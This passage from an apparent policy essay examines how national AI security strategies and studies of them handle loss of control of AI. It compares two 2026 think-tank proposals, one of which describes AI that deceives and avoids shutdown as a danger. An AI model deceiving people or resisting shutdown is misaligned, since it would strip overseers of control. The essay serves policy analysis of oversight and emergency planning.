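Guo and Zhang analysed official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, all from 2023 to 2025. They used software to find words that appeared within 15 words of each other and to score how much more often each pair did so than chance would predict, with 1 meaning that the two words always occur together. The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the word most closely tied to *ānquán* ("safety" or "security") was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary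 to regulate different things.

None of their published top-five lists contains a term for human control, but the results depend heavily on the choice of texts. Their American material included Biden's 2023 order, which deals at length with civilian subjects, and words such as "education", "employment" and "finance" were prominent in the results. The 2017 National Security Strategy and Hegseth's memorandum would surely have produced different words.

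Other researchers code documents by hand, and their choice of categories can predetermine the result. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores AI policies separately on national security and on safety. It defines national security as protection from adversaries who use AI, and gives a weight of 15 percent each to export controls, cyber defence, and coordination between agencies and allies. It counts human oversight and testing under safety. A law to stop an American laboratory from losing control of its own model would therefore score low on national security, even if it did a lot to protect the country.

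*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) sorts national strategies by their objectives. It started with eight broad categories from earlier literature, including national security and economic competitiveness, and ended up with twelve. This is a reasonable way to learn what governments want from AI, but it is less suited to learning what they fear. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) uses a more open method. It draws its categories from the strategies themselves and records the exact passage behind each code, so readers can disagree with a particular decision, such as counting Spain's new university courses as support for research.

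*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) coded documents line by line and allowed several labels per passage. It relied on expertise and group review, and did not measure how often two coders agreed. That is a serious gap for a word like "control", because two careful people could easily label "loss of control" in the Pentagon's 2012 directive differently. A good study of loss of control would have two people separately sort each passage by what "control" means and what instruction accompanies it, and then publish their disagreements.

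### The case for leaving it out

A reasonable defence of documents that say little about loss of control is that a security strategy exists to deal with adversaries. Its readers command soldiers, spies and diplomats, who can deter, watch or negotiate with other people but cannot deter a misaligned model. Covering every serious danger would also make the strategy longer and less useful, and others may be better placed to handle loss of control.

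Naming a danger without proposing a remedy also changes little. Britain's 2021 strategy treated the risk of "non-aligned" AGI as serious, but five years later ministers were still "considering" how to protect essential services against loss of control of AI.

Both points are good, but neither justifies omitting the subject entirely. Security strategies cover some dangers that no enemy causes. Trump's 2017 strategy dealt with pandemics, including natural outbreaks, because a disease can kill as many people as a war and the government needs a plan for it. Leaving the subject to a civilian agency works only if an agency has that job, and after 2025 it was no longer clear that CAISI did.

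The claim that there is no remedy is also getting weaker. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) offer policymakers practical tools for preparing, and point out that recent legal frameworks, including one in California, already address loss of control. Sometimes the first step is to make someone responsible for finding remedies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that respondents saw no mechanism for acting on a warning sign, and an agency could create such a mechanism without knowing how to align a superintelligence.

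### Two proposals from 2026

Two think tank papers show what a broader security strategy might contain. The America First Policy Institute, founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, published *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026) on 15 May, three weeks before NSPM-11. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), published in January, reports on a meeting of about 80 people, including two Democratic members of Congress, at the US Capitol the previous September. The Future of Life Institute funded both that meeting and the survey, so their findings are not fully independent evidence of opinion in Washington.

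| | Mahmood | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Hostile states, terrorists and criminals with powerful AI | Misuse, accidental escalation, and AI that pursues the wrong goals |
| China | Deny it chips and models, and perhaps disable dangerous foreign projects | Don't assume a simple race to AGI; coordinate with allies |
| Testing | Agencies test frontier models independently | The same, plus safety standards for high-risk uses |
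| Emergency plans | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Misuse, escalation and loss of control |
| Loss of control | Not named; one mention of "large-scale malfunction" | Described, including deception and avoiding shutdown |

Mahmood rejects "safetyism" and "doomerism", but both plans call for the government to hire more people who understand AI, test the most capable models itself, and prepare for crises. Mahmood also warns that agents in important roles could malfunction on a large scale in ways that are hard to predict. An official who took that warning seriously could add loss of control to the list of emergencies without changing the rest of the plan.

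The Federation goes further and suggests that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies run war games on loss of control, and that a new hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, collect reports of warning signs. Both would cost little, and a war game would quickly show whether anyone has the authority to shut down a data centre. But the Federation presents these only as options for discussion, and neither paper sets a deadline.

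Mahmood and the Federation disagree most about speed. Mahmood wants to widen the American lead by deregulating AI infrastructure, while the Federation warns that promoting adoption and competitiveness can also increase exposure to loss of control. Including that danger in a strategy would require deciding in advance what evidence would justify slowing down and who would give the order. This is the hardest part, and neither of them does it.

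Mahmood wants the United States to require adversaries to prove, by technical means, that they are not using AI to threaten American lives. This may also be the most promising idea for dealing with loss of control. China would be very unlikely to accept such inspections if they applied only to China. If American laboratories accepted them too, the same methods could help each government check that the other's companies still had control of their systems.
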